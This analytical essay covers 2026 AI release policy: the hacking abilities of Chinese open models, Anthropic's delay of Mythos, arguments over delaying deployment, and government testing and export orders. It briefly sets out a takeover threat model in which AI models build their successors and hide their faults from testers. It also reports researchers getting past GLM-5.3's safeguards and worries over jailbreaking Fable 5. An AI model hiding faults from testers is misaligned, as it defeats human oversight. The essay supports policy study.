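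The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July and planned to publish its weights within two weeks. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well behind the leading American models. It completed the 32-step attack once in 10 attempts and averaged 17 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In a separate test based on 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so on about 20 of them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks.

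GLM-5.3 came much closer. Z.ai published its weights in late August, after the two-week delay. In Anthropic's tests it produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos (The Straits Times, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*). Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts, and wrote that the models Anthropic had expected "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial reason to stress the Chinese model's weak safeguards. But the US government's testers also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems.

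| Model | Public from (2026) | Days after 7 April | What an attacker had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 16 | Get past OpenAI's safeguards; somewhat weaker model |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 63 | Get past Anthropic's filters |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 100 | Very little; much weaker model |
| GLM-5.3 | Late August | About 143 | Download it and get past weak safeguards |

Defenders therefore had nearly five months before attackers could freely use a model that did about as well on at least one important test. This was less time than the experts had expected. That spring, *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, had cited an estimate that Chinese models were seven months behind.

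Anthropic's decision to withhold the model doesn't account for all of that time. After 9 June, filters on Fable 5 kept its hacking skills from the public. Compared with releasing a filtered version at once, withholding Mythos Preview gained at most 63 days, and only against people able to defeat such filters. That time could still have been valuable, because Anthropic did not yet have filters it trusted in April.

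### The argument against delaying public release

Some people who worry a great deal about AI think this kind of delay does more harm than good. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over their own development. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the group's blog, AI Futures Notes, argues against holding back public releases unless the company also slows its development and internal use of AI.

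The argument starts with a possible path to an AI takeover, in which a company uses a model internally to build a more capable successor, then uses that one to build the next. The takeover might not happen until a much later model is in public use, but the models that did the research would already have determined the later model's goals. Safety checks just before a public release would therefore come too late, especially if a very capable model could hide its faults from testers or if someone had stolen its weights.

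The longer a company holds a model back, the further public understanding falls behind what the company has. In *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few senior officials see AI improving explosively, while the public uses models that are months older, so few people realise they need to act. As with a policy of internal use only, delay concentrates power in the company and leaves the public facing a larger jump at release. Outside researchers also go without the best tools for making AI safer.

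Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos internally on 24 February, 105 days before the public got Fable 5. The post argues that Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training it, because a model of that strength posed little risk of a global catastrophe. It also argues that releasing a model only to selected partners loses most of the benefits of a public release.

The author takes the objections seriously and is "far from confident". Delay probably reduces misuse over the following weeks and months, but its effect over one to five years is unclear, since public use also reveals risks and lets more defenders prepare. The largest drawback of early release may be that rivals use a public model to speed up their own research, or train their models on its answers. That would shorten the leading company's lead, which a cautious company might need in order to slow down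 later.

The strongest reply is that an attack can be worth preventing even if it isn't a global catastrophe. If criminals had been able to use Mythos Preview freely in April, they could have attacked hospitals and small companies that had no chance to update their software. Epoch AI concluded that if such skills became widely available, people would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks. Holding a model back helps hospitals and small companies even if the benefit lasts only a few months.

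The events of 2026 also weaken the claim that society can't prepare without public access. On 28 May, before Fable 5 came out, Red Hat and its owner IBM announced Project Lightwell, a $5 billion effort to repair open-source software. The US government followed in July with Gold Eagle, a programme for receiving and fixing reported flaws. Anthropic's announcement and the UK institute's published tests had been enough to prompt these efforts. But these were large organisations responding to a danger that experts had measured. The post is mainly about what happens when an AI can do the research itself, which a company could keep quieter.

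### The training delay of November 2026

The steps Anthropic announced in November were an improvement by the post's standard. The pause on general releases widens the gap, but the delay of at least six weeks in pretraining and the 14-day wait before capabilities research slow work inside the company.

Training delays may have very little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, the AI Futures Project (2026) modelled a training delay of at least 42 days and estimated that it would postpone those capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay's length.

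This is less strange than it sounds. The delay affects the date only if Anthropic would otherwise have been first, and its smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that Anthropic had a one-in-three chance of being first and could later make up four-fifths of the lost time. The average postponement would then be

42 × 1/3 × 1/5 = 2.8 days

These fractions are not the forecasters' own, but they show how quickly the effect of one company's sacrifice shrinks when its rivals carry on. Anthropic's own loss could be much larger. It warned investors in its stock market filing that safety measures could slow its progress "relative to competitors", Tech Trenches reports.

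Amodei doesn't claim that six weeks will be enough. He calls Anthropic's measures first steps towards following the law he proposes, and he hopes to formalise them. That law would limit how fast companies may use AI to improve AI. On this view, the delay is useful because it shows that a leading company can tolerate one, so lawmakers can ask the same of every company. If that worked, the forecast of 2 to 3 days would greatly understate the delay's effect. If no other company follows, the forecast is probably about right.

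Anthropic also wanted the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal. A thief who copied a model like Mythos could use it without any filters, and defenders would lose their head start that day. Better security could therefore protect the head start for later models too. A forecast of when dangerous capabilities first appear would not include that benefit.

A delay also matters more when little time remains. The AI Futures Project had shortened its AI timelines in November. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, was less certain, but thought the chance that a superintelligence able to fully automate AI research would arrive in 2027 was not far below half. If that happened, six weeks would be a considerable share of the time left to prepare, but Anthropic would gain that time only if its competitors also waited.

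### What would make a delay worth more

A larger lead would help only if it were over the models that attackers can get. Epoch AI estimated Mythos Preview's lead at seven months by comparing it with the trend among leading models, which implies that other labs would have reached its level around November. But GLM-5.3 matched it on one of Anthropic's tests in August, and an attacker needs only one model that is good enough. A developer deciding how long to wait should therefore watch the best open model more closely than the average of its competitors.

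Other companies can lengthen a head start or end it. Z.ai added two weeks by holding back GLM-5.3's weights, and it could have added months. Companies might wait longer if they didn't expect a rival to benefit. Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz thinks the lead is even larger. That is an argument for American companies to slow down together, but it is weaker for hacking skills, since a Chinese open model was only about four months behind in September.

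Defenders can do most about the speed of repair, because they can improve it without a rival's consent. By October, Lightwell had fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. That is nearly twice as many as Anthropic's ledger lists as fixed, though IBM and Red Hat say they have put 20,000 engineers on the project. A volunteer who maintains a program alone can't do the same, and may need funding before an extra month makes any difference.

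## Who decides on a release: the company, its rivals or the government

How long a model stays in the lab depends first on a few people at the company that built it. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive appoints makes the final decision and accepts any risk that remains after safeguards. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company's leaders choose the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group. They can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it complies with new laws, refers to the same procedure.

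Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, to agree that the company has assessed the risks properly and that a release can go ahead. They then send their decision and the risk report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

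At both companies, the chief executive is also responsible for revenue. A company can still decide not to release a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI's framework doesn't commit the company to telling the public when its leaders overrule their safety advisers.

### The rival clause

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI may also lower the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to prove that they are.

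Suppose a rival publishes a model that can automate attacks on well-defended companies, with filters that a beginner can get past. Attackers now have that ability whatever OpenAI does, so OpenAI's strict filters prevent less harm but still annoy its customers. Relaxing them could be reasonable, but the careless rival's safeguards would then set the minimum for OpenAI's. A third lab with the same clause allowing this could follow, and the clause doesn't require anyone to restore the old level later. OpenAI itself also judges whether it has met the conditions.

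If Anthropic's risk report justifies going ahead largely because rivals' models are already dangerous, the board and the trust must both approve it. In its policy, Anthropic also makes two promises that depend on competitors, which apply only to models that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If every competitor at the same level has strong protections, Anthropic will match or exceed them, but this promise lapses if even one of those competitors lacks them. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

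### Testing by agreement

A government can set rules for all the labs in its country at once, but until June 2026 the US government mainly tested models by agreement with the labs. Its AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a 2023 order by President Biden, made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that people had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI.

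On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that the agreements let government staff test models before and after release, including on classified systems. Developers may supply versions with fewer safeguards or none, so testers can see what a model could do for someone who had bypassed them. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. The companies can use the results to improve their products, but CAISI cannot make them do so.

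President Trump went a little further on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the two sides could choose together. Trump had withdrawn an earlier version of the order because of concerns that it might hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

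Those 30 days come before trusted access, so the public could wait considerably longer. The tests also measure only hacking ability, so a model that was good at biology but poor at hacking would not count as covered. The order rules out using this process as the basis for a compulsory licence.

### The June order against Anthropic

Ten days later the government used a different power, export controls, to stop a release. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the version with hacking filters that Anthropic had released to the public three days earlier. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone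 rather than try to sort its users by nationality. The law firm knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls on a particular frontier model.

Officials feared that someone could jailbreak Fable 5 and use it to find flaws in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and complained that it had received no detailed written evidence. It also argued that no company could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

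The concern had a factual basis, since British testers had made some progress towards a universal jailbreak before the launch. The two sides disagreed about how hard the model had to be to jailbreak, and neither could cite a published standard.

Access returned in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies qualified. Fable 5 was available again to users worldwide from 1 July, 19 days after the order.

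Lutnick's letter praised "significant progress", but Wingrove and Metz could not establish what Anthropic had done to satisfy him. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company promised to let federal authorities test frontier models before release. It also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them. Such a scale could have made the June dispute much easier to settle.

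Anthropic's existing conflict with the government made the episode harder to judge. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March, after it refused to let the military use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. According to Politico, Amodei had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. None of this shows that the security concern was a pretext, but officials didn't publish their evidence, so outsiders can't rule that out.

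OpenAI was more accommodating. On 26 June it announced that, at the administration's request, it would first offer its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. The general release followed on 9 July. OpenAI was formally free to refuse, though it had just seen the government take a competitor's best model off the market.

### An unpublished framework and a voluntary accord

The process Trump ordered in June was due by 1 August. On 4 August, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia reviewed a draft in Washington. The White House planned to show it only to companies that might take part, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

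The government has a good reason to keep its tests secret, because companies could train their models to pass them. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, warned that labs might game the benchmarks used in regulation. But the government could keep its test questions classified and still publish the level of ability that triggers a review and what happens to a model that causes concern. Without that information, a company can't plan for a review, and the public can't tell whether officials treat all companies alike.

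On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he now prefers to artificial intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine describes the accord's four layers of checks. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and have both an internal team and an independent outsider check that the monitoring works. A board committee should oversee all of this and make sure that someone fixes the problems.

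The accord, which followed the summer's break-ins, calls on companies to ensure that their models do not hack into other systems in unintended ways. But it creates no legal duties, and its published terms give no outsider the power to stop a release. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign.

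### Speed limits and moving targets

David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, wrote in June that restricting access to the best American models departed from the strategy for winning the race with China. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* describes a fear that the government will slow down American companies while Chinese companies face no such limit. It also cites two security evaluations as showing that Chinese systems had already caught up at hacking.

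That overstates how close the race was. In July the British institute estimated that the best open models, most of them Chinese, were four to seven months behind at hacking. A 30-day review would take up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead, measured from release to release. The company could still use the model internally and train the next one during the review. The June order is better evidence for Sacks, because it cut off foreign customers without warning. Businesses that lost Fable 5 had a new reason to prefer a Chinese model whose weights they could download and keep.

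Other critics objected more to the uncertainty than to the delay. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Axios, "This is how you crash the U.S. AI market". Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supports clear regulation but finds it hard to build a business around "a moving target". Pincus and Sacks both opposed what happened in June, but a published rule with a fixed deadline would address only Pincus's objection.

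Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription service, thought the government's involvement was important if it could balance safety with broad access. People who want compulsory tests can point out that the companies that most need a review are the least likely to volunteer for one. The largest labs did cooperate in 2026. Google, for example, gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July and to Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn. But that cooperation came soon after the order against Anthropic, so it doesn't show that companies would volunteer without fear of government action.

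### What the law already requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to report on the risks of new models, and to notify the state of critical safety incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, report serious incidents and keep technical documentation for officials. Neither law requires approval before a release, though the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model afterwards.

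These laws affect which risks a company has to consider. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its Preparedness Framework tracks (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). The document it wrote to comply with the two laws includes "harmful manipulation", although OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory. That document's threshold for severe harm, a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, is far lower than the Preparedness Framework's.

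State laws may not last in their present form. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June that a bipartisan draft in Congress would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws.

### Amodei's proposed law

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that laws requiring only transparency made sense in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the dangers would take. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview ended that period. He wants AI to be regulated the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, which cannot carry passengers until they have passed technical tests.

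Under his proposal, any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo outside tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. It could use this power only for those four dangers, and the law would include protections against political favouritism. Companies would also have to secure their models' weights and report incidents promptly.

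In June, such a law would have given both sides an independent test result. It would still have needed to define unacceptable risk, which Anthropic and the Commerce Department disagreed about. Anthropic may also settle for less than Amodei proposed, if Nathan Calvin is right that its draft bill in Congress was weak.

The proposal could also protect the companies that already lead, because they can pay for testing and legal staff and have other products to sell while they wait. Anthropic still had Claude Opus 4.8 when it lost Fable 5 for 19 days, but a start-up with a single model would have had no income. Large companies are also helping to write the standards, including the jailbreak scale. Because nobody can reverse a release of open weights, a regulator would have to be stricter with their developers before release, which would hold back some of the leading labs' cheapest competitors.

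Amodei's threshold for computing power partly addresses this objection. It would exempt most small companies, and for a company that can afford to train a model above the threshold, the tests would probably be a minor expense. A legal deadline for finishing them would limit the delay. But developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power, so dangerous models would eventually fall below any fixed threshold. Lowering it would cover those models, but also many small companies whose models pose little danger.
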